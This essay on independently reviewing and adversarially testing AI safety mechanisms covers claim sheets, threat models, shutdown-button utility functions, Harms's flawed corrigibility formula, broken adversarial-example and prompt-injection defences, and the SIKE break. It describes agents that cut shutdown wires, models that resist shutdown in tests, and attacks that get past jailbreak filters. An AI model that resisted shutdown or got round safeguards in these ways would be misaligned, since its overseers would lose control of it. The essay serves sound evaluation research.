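# Independent Review and Adversarial Evaluation of Proposed AI Safety Mechanisms

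## Safety mechanisms and the claims made for them

An AI safety mechanism is any method proposed for making an AI system behave safely, such as a goal written in mathematics, a way of training a model, or a filter around a chatbot. Adversarial evaluation is a deliberate attempt to make the mechanism fail, so that its weaknesses are found before an accident or a hostile user exposes them. Independent review is examination by people who did not make the proposal, do not gain from its success and can publish what they find. The two are often done together, but a company can attack its own filter, and an outsider can check a proof without attacking anything.

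Independent adversarial evaluation comes from computer security, where designers of ciphers expect strangers to attack them. It entered machine learning in the 2010s, when researchers discovered adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier go wrong) and then quickly broke most of the published defences against them. Defences for language models have since had the same problem. Before a mechanism can be tested this way, someone has to state what it should achieve and under what conditions, precisely enough that an attack could prove the claim false.

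### Three kinds of mechanism

A formal objective is a mathematical quantity for an agent to maximise, written so that its consequences can be derived. The usual quantity is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it ranks them by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action. Suppose an agent gets 10 for finishing a job and 0 if its operators switch it off first, and there is an even chance that they will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 5. If it cuts the wire to the switch, the delay lowers the value of the finished job to 9, but the job is sure to finish, so the expected utility is 9. The agent therefore cuts the wire, even though its utility function has no term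 for survival.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for utility functions without this consequence. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators, and not to resist or manipulate them. One of their candidates compensates the agent for being shut down by giving it exactly the utility it expected from carrying on. In the example above, leaving the switch alone is now worth 10 whether or not anyone uses it, and cutting the wire is still worth 9, so the agent leaves the wire intact.

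Training methods change the model itself. Some are meant to prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, a web page might contain a line telling an assistant to forward the user's private files. StruQ, one of twelve defences that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested, is one such method. Its developers generate injections, partly with hand-written rules and partly by automatic optimisation, and train the model to ignore them. The premise is that a model which has learned to ignore many known attacks will also ignore new ones.

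A safeguard is a defence that developers train into a language model or place around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, which Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. The system targets requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little compute, screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which needs more compute because it combines the probe with a separate language model trained to recognise harmful conversations. Most exchanges never reach the second stage, which keeps the total compute down.

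### What makes a claim refutable

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim in software engineering roughly as a statement about a system that someone can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence. Much of what people write about AI safety does not meet this definition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business settings, and treats this absolute claim as a placeholder for more specific ones. A comparative claim, for example that a new version is at least as safe as the old one on certain benchmarks, is easier to test, but it offers little assurance if the old version was unsafe.

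*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims, such as that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public test set, from normative ones, such as that it is safe enough to release. Anyone with the prompts, the scoring rules and the right version of the model can rerun the test and check the 94% figure. Concluding that the model is safe enough takes a further argument, and readers tend not to notice that this argument is missing when they are given a percentage.

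When a claim about a defence against an adversary is incomplete, it usually lacks a threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge, control, goals and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written for defences of image classifiers, that without a threat model a proposal is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If "robust" comes with no conditions, a proponent can dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, or a critic can refute the claim by supposing an attacker who rewrites the network's weights (the numbers set by training).

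Once its conditions are stated, a claim that no attack of a certain kind succeeds can be refuted by a single valid counterexample, meaning a situation that meets the stated assumptions but in which the promised property fails. A thousand failed attacks do not establish the claim, because the next one may work. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that watching a system fail can show that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Random testing is especially weak evidence, because an adversary who searches deliberately may find in an afternoon a fault that a million random trials would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion times has just under a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials.

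The asymmetry between refuting and confirming a claim applies only to general claims. If a developer says only that a filter misses fewer than 1% of the prompts in a fixed set, one miss does not refute the claim, and counting the misses can confirm or refute it. Herley also shows that no evidence can refute the common claim that a measure is *necessary*, meaning that any system without it is insecure. To refute it, someone would have to show a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley reports using a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that does not show the password was secure. A reviewer should therefore ask for the claim that a mechanism is *sufficient* under stated conditions, and set aside any claim that it is necessary.

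Mathematical proof can partly establish security for formal objectives, but every such proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Trained models offer less basis for a proof. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that developers adopt most mitigations because they appear to work. The case for a safeguard then rests largely on failed attacks, so the claim that it works depends partly on how hard the attackers tried.

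### The claim sheet

A claim sheet is a short document, agreed before testing starts, that sets out what the reviewers will try to refute. Most of its elements already exist in current practice. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, makes stating the requirements the first of five steps. It shows how to turn a usage policy's rule that users are not allowed to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. An experiment can show that this requirement is not met, whereas the policy rule only states what users are permitted to do. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors submit a "claim inventory" with each paper, listing every safety claim, its scope and the material others need to check it.

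The sheet needs five entries: the promised property, the assumptions, the attacker's knowledge and budget, the permitted loss of usefulness, and what counts as a break. The property should be read together with the definition of a break, because a small change in that definition can reverse the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues define a break unusually clearly. Their headline result is that, in more than 1,700 hours of attacks by hired testers, no single attack on the final system drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. To judge this, their testing protocol has language models write a list of criteria for each question, and an answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the undefended model's answer. They also set a lower threshold, a "high-risk vulnerability", for an attack that gets harmful answers to more than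 five questions. On an intermediate version of the system, testers sent 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no attack that answered every question. Whether that version counts as broken depends on which definition the sheet recorded before testing.

A safety claim's assumptions define the system it applies to. The scope statement that Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend specifies which version of the model was tested, in what environment, with which surrounding components active, and what remains uncertain about applying the results to real use. For a formal objective, the assumptions are mathematical, for instance that the agent has finitely many actions and knows the probability of each outcome. Assumptions also determine what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within the defence's own threat model to count as a break.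 If a defence is meant to withstand changes to an image up to a certain size on one measure of distance, a successful attack that is small only on a different measure is useful research and may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim. That seems right, but a reviewer should report such an attack just as prominently as a break, because a defence that meets its claim offers no protection if real attackers don't keep to the limits it assumes.

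Kerckhoffs' principle, as people now apply it, is that a designer should assume the attacker knows the design. It comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the system fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which its users can change at will, has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at every query meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By the same reasoning, a filter that relies on an undisclosed list of forbidden words is a weak defense, because a patient user can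 work out the list by trial and error.

The principle means that the sheet should assume an attacker who has the company's filters, and that the reviewer who plays that attacker should get them. It does not require the company to publish them. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and need not go to everyone involved.

An attacker can know a defence's design without having the model's weights, so the sheet has to list access separately. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's full architecture and parameters, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift with each small change to the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for each possible next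 word or just the finished text. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything between white-box and black-box access, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. If people can reach a model only through a company's website, it may be fair to assume an attacker who has read everything about the defence but sees only text, though this assumption is no longer fair once the weights are public.

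Budget covers queries, hours, computing power and skill. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to beat. They add that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. That is a reasonable standard for the word "robust". A weaker claim can still be worth making, such as that a filter stops amateurs who spend an evening on it, as long as the sheet states those limits. The results for the intermediate version of Anthropic's system depended on the attackers' budget. Participants in the company's bounty programme found no attack that got every question answered, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

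The sheet must also record whether the attacker may adapt. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, adds two conditions: the attacker starts work after the defence is completely specified, and only the threat model restricts what the attacker may try. If the defenders then repair the defence, the attacker may study the repaired version. Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. Prompt Sandwiching, a defence against prompt injection, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model working on that request. On a benchmark's static attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates (the share of attempts in which a defence fails) as low as 1%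 for defences of this type. Their adaptive search raised the rate for Prompt Sandwiching above 95%.

The sheet needs an entry for lost usefulness and added computing, because a model that refuses all requests never helps a criminal and would otherwise pass every test. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38% and added 23% to the computing bill. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the term "safety tax" for the performance that a mechanism takes away, and argues that some technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high one. The sheet should set the largest tax the proposer will accept. Otherwise, the proposer can respond to each successful attack by making the filter stricter, without having to disclose the effect on ordinary users.

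*The Same Zero* (2026), a study of security for language-model agents, gives each defence a card naming the attack that its classifiers predict will break it. The classifiers froze the cards before they had data on the outcomes. A proposer who also records such a prediction in advance gives the reviewer a place to start, and cannot say afterwards that the weakness was obvious all along.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

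The shutdown problem shows how far a vague wish can go towards a precise claim. Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. An agent takes an action; its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which; the agent then takes a final action. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which is their first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function $U$ that meets five requirements:

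1. If someone presses the button, $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises $U_N$.

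Each requirement rules out behavior that the others would allow. An agent could obey every press of the button and still ensure that no press ever reaches it, like the agent that cut the wire. Soares and colleagues point out that if the reward for shutting down is too large, an agent might deliberately cause harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. The requirement about other agents covers, for example, software that the agent writes to run heavy machinery, which might keep running after the agent has stopped. The last requirement covers usefulness, because an agent that does nothing would satisfy the others.

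The requirements about preventing and causing a button press are fairly easy to write as inequalities, but maximizing $U_N$ "in all other respects" conflicts with making successors obedient, which takes time and effort that the agent would otherwise use to maximize $U_N$. The list doesn't specify how much effort the agent should divert. Without a limit, the agent might use excessive resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. The paper calls these requirements intuitive, and proves that the utility functions it examines fail to meet some of them.

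Other writers have changed the list. By Thorstad's account, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced it in 2024 to shutting down on command, neither preventing nor causing the command, and otherwise pursuing goals competently. Thorstad limits the requirements to stated circumstances and drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic should perhaps encourage its operators to stop it. Since an agent could meet Thorstad's requirements without meeting those from 2015, a claim to solve the shutdown problem is incomplete unless the proposer names the list.

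### One vague sentence, two claims

Take the sentence "the system will not resist shutdown". It leaves open which system, whose request, what resisting consists of and how often is too often. For a formal objective, the apparatus of Soares and colleagues supplies a replacement. Write $v_N(a)$ for the value of $U_N$ that the agent expects if it takes first action $a$ and nobody presses the button, $p(\text{press}; a)$ for the probability of a press after $a$, and $E[U; a]$ for the expected utility of $a$ under the combined function. The claim is that in every case of the three-step model, for any two first actions $a$ and $b$,

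if $v_N(a) > v_N(b)$ and $p(\text{press}; a) > p(\text{press}; b)$, then $E[U; a] > E[U; b]$.

This means that the agent never gives up any of its normal goal to make a press less likely. The wire-cutting agent, with its own utility function, is a counterexample. Let $a$ be leaving the switch alone and $b$ be cutting the wire. Then $v_N$ is 10 for $a$ and 9 for $b$, and the probability of a press is 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so both conditions hold. But the expected utility is 5 for $a$ and 9 for $b$, when it should be higher for $a$.

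The formal claim is also narrower than the informal sentence it replaces. Soares and colleagues warn that the two conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that reassures its programmers by spending extra effort on making a subagent obedient meets the conditions without manipulating anyone, while a manipulation that requires no sacrifice from the agent does not meet them. A proposer who proves the inequality should therefore claim only the inequality.

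A language model has no $U$ to inspect, so the claim has to be about what the model does in a described test. Thorstad describes a suitable test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, which each model requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, they warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, and some models did so in most runs. The table fills in a claim sheet for the formal claim and for a behavioural claim based on this test. The numbers in the behavioural column are illustrative.

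| Entry | Formal claim | Behavioural claim |
|---|---|---|
| Promised property | The agent never accepts a loss in $U_N$ to make a press less likely | With any permitted wording of the task, the model resists in at most 1% of runs |
| Assumptions | Three steps, finitely many actions, known probabilities, a correct $U_S$ | One named model version, the mathematics task, a clear instruction to allow shutdown in every prompt |
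| Attacker's knowledge and budget | The agent's own maximisation, which considers every available action | A reviewer who knows the training method, sees only text and may send 5,000 queries |
| Permitted cost | None: with no press, the agent maximises $U_N$ | At most one percentage point fewer problems solved when no shutdown is due |
| What counts as a break | Two actions that meet both conditions and that $U$ ranks the wrong way round | One wording, submitted by the reviewer, with which the model resists in 8 or more of 300 fresh runs |

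The break in the behavioural column has to allow for chance, unlike the one in the formal column. If a model's true rate of resistance with some wording is exactly 1%, it will resist in eight or more of 300 independent runs only about one time in a hundred, so a result that high is good evidence that the rate is above the limit. The runs must be made after the reviewer has chosen the wording, because a reviewer who has tried hundreds of wordings will have picked the one that produced the most resistance, partly by luck. If the model passes, with no resistance in 300 runs, that is good evidence that the rate is below about 1% for the wording the reviewer submitted. For all other wordings, the only evidence is that the reviewer failed to find a worse one in 5,000 queries.

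## Why an author's own checking is not enough

Authors have usually tried and failed to break their own safety mechanisms before outsiders see them. This is weaker evidence that a mechanism works than it seems, because in the cases where somebody kept count, outsiders then broke the mechanism far more often than not. The clearest example of an author missing a flaw in a formal objective is a formula for corrigibility that was public for seventeen months before its author noticed that an agent maximising it would ruin the world.

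### A formula for power

In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a series of essays on corrigibility. A corrigible AI would work to keep its principal, the person it answers to, able to direct and correct it. The overview, *CAST* (2024), argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, because other goals may give it reasons to resist correction. Most of the series describes corrigible behaviour in words and short stories, but one essay tries to express it mathematically, beginning with a definition of power.

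Harms's idea is that people have power over some part of the world when their values shape it *through their deliberate actions*. He imagines a queen, Alice, whose servants ignore her orders but read her body language and always bring her favourite dish. Alice gets what she wants, yet she has no power over her diet, since ordering something else would make no difference. The definition therefore has to separate what people do from what they want, and it does so by imagining cases in which the two come apart:

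$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v,v' \sim Q,\; a \sim P(A|x,v),\\ d \sim P(D|x,v',a)}}[v(d)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\substack{v,v' \sim Q,\; a' \sim P(A|x,v'),\\ d' \sim P(D|x,v',a')}}[v(d')]$$

$x$ is the situation, including how the AI behaves in it. $v$ and $v'$ are sets of values, which are functions that give every outcome a number. They are drawn at random from a fixed distribution $Q$ that favours simple values. $P$ is an estimate of how the world works: $P(A|x,v)$ gives the chance of each action by a person with values $v$, and $P(D|x,v',a)$ gives the chance of each outcome when a person with values $v'$ takes action $a$. In both terms, the person has values $v'$ and the outcome is scored by $v$. The person acts as someone with values $v$ would in the first term, and acts on their own values $v'$ in the second. Power is how much better the outcome is, judged by $v$, when the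 person's action expresses $v$ instead of an unrelated set of values.

The definition gives sensible numbers for the queen's dinner. Suppose Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and each other dish 15% of the time, the expected value of her dinner is 44.5. An order that expressed random values would give her 13.3 on average, so her power is about 31. Servants who always obey raise it to about 57, and servants who read her body language and ignore her orders reduce it to zero. Harms then averaged this quantity over all the values Alice might have had. To discourage brainwashing, the full objective multiplied the increase in power an AI causes by a measure of how little the AI changes its principal's values.

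### What the minus sign does

When Harms published the flaw he gave a simplified form of the definition that makes it easier to see. Assume that an action reveals exactly the values behind it, and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it chooses. Its policy is then a function $f$ with two inputs, the person's real values and the values that the action reveals, and

$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v' \sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big].$$

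Harms originally expected the AI to simply obey. He reasoned that to do well on the first term, it has to satisfy whatever values the action reveals, and that it can't do much damage through the second term because there it has no access to $v$, the values that will score the outcome. But he overlooked that $f$ can compare its two inputs. A policy can obey when they differ, which earns the maximum score on the first term, and do something else entirely when they match.

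A very small example shows the effect. There are two equally likely sets of values, A and B. Each has a preferred world, worth 1 under that set and 0 under the other. A third, ruined world is worth −100 under both. The obedient policy always produces the world that the action specifies. The ruining policy does the same when the action and the real values differ, but produces the ruined world when they match. Each entry below is the first term minus the second.

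| Scoring values $v$ | Real values $v'$ | Obedient policy | Ruining policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 50.5 |

When $v$ and $v'$ coincide, the same outcome appears in both terms and cancels, so ruining the world doesn't lower the agent's score. When they differ, the ruined world appears only in the second term, where the minus sign turns a loss of 100 into a gain of 100. If the ruined world is worth $-R$, the ruining policy scores $(1+R)/2$, which rises as the ruin gets worse, while obedience stays at 0.5.

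People mostly act on their own values, so the policy ruins everything in the ordinary case. It behaves well mostly in imaginary cases that count only through the averages. Harms concluded that such an agent could easily raise its score by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as possible into things that people with typical values find repellent.

Collecting the terms shows why some simple tests would miss this. When a person with values A honestly asks for what A prefers, A's own rating of the resulting outcome is added to the score once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. B's rating is subtracted once. The agent therefore does best by giving A whatever B would hate most. If the two preferred worlds are the only options, that is A's preferred world, and the agent looks perfectly obedient. The problem appears only when the options include something that everybody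 hates. The dinner example has no such option, because Harms drew the value of each dish at random from the same range, so no dish is bad on average.

The obvious repair is to drop the negative term and maximise the first term alone. The ruining policy then scores −100 in two of the four cases and 1 in the other two, an average of −49.5. The obedient policy scores 1 in all four, so the ranking reverses. Harms still found this version worrying, because people's words are often ambiguous. When an action doesn't show which values are behind it, the AI does best by serving whichever values are most typical. If most of those would benefit from an AI with more power, it might gather power until the ambiguity is resolved, which is itself incorrigible behaviour. It would at least have a reason to give people a clear way of saying what they want.

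Harms also considered keeping the minus sign but drawing new real values for the second term, so that it no longer consists only of cases where actions match values. In the small world, this puts obedience ahead by 0.5 to 0.25. But adding an outcome for each of A and B, worth 0.9 to the one who asks and −100 to the other, easily breaks it again, because a policy that always delivers the asker's new outcome scores 50.45. Harms distrusted the patch, partly because the minus sign was still there, and decided to keep the formalism only as a cautionary tale.

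### How the flaw came to light

Harms published the correction on 19 November 2025. He had found the flaw himself, but by accident, while working through a toy problem at the request of a forum user who writes as Towards_Keeperhood. He said that none of the other researchers who had read the work seemed to have noticed the flaw. He added that not many people had scrutinised the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no colleague at MIRI had seriously vetted it.

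So it would be wrong to say that experts examined and approved the formula. *CAST* thanks eight people for early feedback, including Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, but the acknowledgments don't show who, if anyone, checked the equations. One admirer reports thinking about the series more than about everything else posted on the forum in 2024 combined, but admits to not having paid much attention to the formalism. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

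Readers who did engage with the mathematics asked about other parts of it. One objected to the measure of how much the AI changes people's values, which Harms had already called inadequate. Another asked whether the AI would gain by forcing its principal to order pizza, and Harms correctly showed that the formula gives such a principal zero power.

Harms himself came close to finding the flaw in 2024. In the original essay, he observed that an AI could raise power, as he defined it, by making each set of values think as badly as possible of the worlds that other values would choose. He called this somewhat worrying and wrote that the second term probably needed more thought. But the calculation behind this remark assumed that the AI responds to an action by doing what the action asks, so it couldn't show that disobedience scores higher.

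He also told readers that the formula was certainly wrong in some way, and that it would be a grave mistake to put it at the heart of training an advanced AI. Even so, five months before the correction, Potham and Harms (2025) published *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, a research plan for language models. It proposes five training methods, one of which rewards the AI according to a mathematically specified measure of corrigibility. The plan cites Harms's 2024 work for the design of that measure but does not print a formula, so a team that followed it might have ended up with a different one. The plan schedules attacks on the trained models, but no attempt to break the measure before anyone trains on it. That order is dangerous if the measure has a flaw like this one, because better training would produce a worse agent.

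### Defences that passed peer review

One formula is little evidence of how often authors miss such problems. Better counts come from research on adversarial examples for image classifiers, where authors made precise claims, tested them and got them through peer review before outsiders attacked the defenses.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's authors had claimed, without formal proof, that it withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which deprive the attacker of a useful signal about how to change the image. Standard attacks therefore failed, although images that would fool the classifier still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, under the threat models their own authors had chosen. The attacks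 could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two defences.

Some of the authors had considered a stronger attack but ruled it out. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its authors had reduced accuracy to 32.8% with an attack on a small set of random patterns, and dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the randomness reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend, another of the seven, cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it. Its authors set aside attacks on the whole system because calculating gradients through the cleaning step was difficult and took a lot of computation. An attack that used an approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% the authors had claimed.

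In another case, the authors' own results gave reason to doubt their evaluation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, it kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box one. White-box attackers know more about the model, so the white-box attack must have been weak. A better attack cut accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

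These authors had often tested too little, but later authors who tried adaptive attacks still missed flaws in their own defences. The share of defences whose authors tried such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen published defences that illustrated different ideas, and circumvented every one. They wrote to all the defences' authors, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The attackers in 2018 had needed to invent techniques, but this time well-known tools were enough, so the defences' authors could in principle have found the breaks themselves. Many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

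Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences to hold, and its authors seemed to them to have done everything right. The defence has a separate detector for each class of image, so if the classifier calls a picture a cat, the cat detector has to agree. Its authors tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the detector scores for wrong classes in general. But an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier has just named, so effort spent on the others is wasted. When Tramèr's team aimed the attack at that one detector, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, which had a similar problem in its test, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Some accuracy remained in both cases, so the defence may be of some use, but its authors had overstated how much because of one badly chosen term in an otherwise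 careful test.

Across the two studies, outside researchers showed that twenty of the twenty-two defences were less robust than claimed. This proportion can't be generalised to all safety mechanisms, because all of these defences were for small changes to a model's input and the thirteen in one of the studies were not a random sample. But every defence had satisfied its authors and a conference's reviewers. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences in 2025, which suggests that the problem is not limited to image classifiers.

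### A cipher that survived for eleven years

Scrutiny by outsiders can also fail. SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to be safe even against quantum computers. It is a version of SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. By 2021 it had attracted a good deal of confidence. In a talk that year, *The Case for SIKE*, Costello disclosed "a strong partisan bias" and put "A decade unscathed" first among ten headings. The slides also quote Daniel Apon of NIST, who called SIKE a fantastic scheme but noted that its underlying mathematical problem was relatively new and asked who could really know.

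SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition for new encryption standards on 5 July 2022 and was broken by the end of the month. *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, by Castryck and Decru, showed how to recover the secret key on an ordinary computer. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post about the attack to a cryptography mailing list on 30 July, quotes about 62 minutes on a single processor core for the version aimed at NIST's lowest security level. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three stronger versions, and noted that the same program took under five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Later improvements cut the 62 minutes to about ten.

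In SIDH each party's secret is an isogeny, a special kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. Each party publishes the curve where the map ends and, because the other party needs this information, where the map sends two agreed points. To exploit those extra points, an attacker guesses the first part of the secret map and combines the guess with the points to build a chain of maps between more complicated surfaces. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that if the guess is correct, the chain ends in a pair of elliptic curves joined in a simple way, which almost never happens with a wrong guess. The attacker can therefore confirm the first part of the secret before moving on to the next, which replaces one infeasibly large search with a series of small ones.

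The theorem was fourteen years old when SIDH appeared, and it took another eleven years for anyone to connect the two. Cryptographers had looked for weaknesses in the meantime. Castryck and Decru's 2023 talk on the attack lists earlier attacks on unusual parameter choices and on reused keys in plain SIDH, but none of them had stopped SIKE from advancing. The weakness was in the additional points, which make SIKE's problem easier than the general problem of finding a map between two such curves. The general problem is still as hard as anyone thought. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that another pair of researchers had started on related ideas.

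SIKE's history shows that a scheme can withstand years of attacks and still have a flaw. Cryptographers had published attacks on SIDH, the protocol underlying SIKE, for years, and a company had offered money for a break, but the flaw went unfound for eleven years. Most safety mechanisms have been tested much less thoroughly. Seventeen months of reading by forum users was therefore unlikely to settle whether a formula is safe.

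### Why authors miss what others find

Part of the reason is selection, which would happen even if every author were careful and honest. Suppose researchers devise 100 mechanisms, 10 of which work, and the authors' own tests expose two-thirds of the 90 faulty ones. The authors abandon those 60 and publish the other 40. Of those 40, 30 are faulty, even though the authors caught most of the faulty mechanisms. Repeating the same tests would expose none of the 30. A reviewer whose tests are equally good, but whose blind spots are unrelated to the authors', would expose 20 of them.

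Those blind spots often come from an assumption built into both the mechanism and its test. Harms built the formula to reward obedience, then studied it with obedience already substituted for the AI's behaviour. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke has a similar flaw in its code. It tries to detect an adversarial image by counting the steps a standard attack needs to change the classifier's output. Its implementation of that attack left out an operation that normally keeps the step size constant, and so did the attack used to evaluate the defence. In that evaluation, two attacks that usually perform within a few percentage points of each other succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, which was a clue to the problem. The defence's developers told Tramèr and colleagues that the omission was deliberate. A simpler attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy on one set of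 images to zero without once triggering the detector.

Authors also stop looking for errors when they like the result. When an attack fails, an outside attacker suspects a bug in the attack and looks for it. The defence's author has much less reason to look, because a failed attack is the result they wanted. While attacking another of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues searched their own code for errors, which led them to test the classifier without the rest of the defence. It was moderately robust by itself, which helped explain why their attack had stalled and gave them reason to believe that the remaining robustness was real. Authors can miss such checks without being dishonest. Harms's formula had given the answers he hoped for on the queen's dinner and on a simple shutdown problem, so it was natural for him to move on to longer sequences of events, where he could already see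 that something was wrong.

Language models can make self-checking even less reliable for someone who works alone, because an author who wants agreement can now get it at any hour. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a guide by eggsyntax, is for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Its warning signs include a model that confirmed the discovery over a long conversation, or with its memory of the user switched on, and an author who has not published peer-reviewed research in the field. AI, mathematics and computer science are among the fields where such claimed discoveries are most common. In some cases the model tells users that their own doubts are evidence for the idea.

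The guide recommends that the author give a written summary to a different model with no memory of the author, and decide before reading the answer how much weight to give it. The prompt should not reveal that the idea is the author's own, since models tend to validate work that users present as their own. If the answer is critical, the author should not take it back to the first model, which will probably explain the criticism away. The author should then state a specific, measurable hypothesis, record in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. The author should ask people for feedback only after that, with the shortest and plainest account possible. The guide is from September 2025 and the models it names are out of date, but the procedure doesn't depend on them.

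This advice fits a new filter or training method better than a formal objective. The guide exempts pure mathematics from the experimental step and says that mathematicians need feedback from another source. In a comment on the guide, Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and suggested asking whether the author really knows the current state of the field. Both points apply to someone proposing a new utility function, who may have no experiment to run and is likely to repeat earlier failures if they haven't read about them. The guide does not treat a model's involvement as a reason to reject an idea, and a reviewer shouldn't either.

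### What independence means

A common objection is that authors know best where their methods are weak, so outsiders will waste time rediscovering what the author could have told them. There is a good deal of truth in this. Harms flagged the second term as a possible problem more than a year before anyone understood what was wrong with it, and he eventually worked it out himself. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" notes that gradient attacks would struggle with its encoding and presents an attack designed to get round that.

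But authors can know where a weakness might be without knowing how bad it is. An otherwise undefended model using thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under the special attack and 0% under the outsiders' attack. Harms included the doubt about the second term in a long list without identifying it as the most important. What authors know is a good reason to ask them for a written list of suspected weaknesses and give it to the reviewers, but not a reason to let authors do the reviewing.

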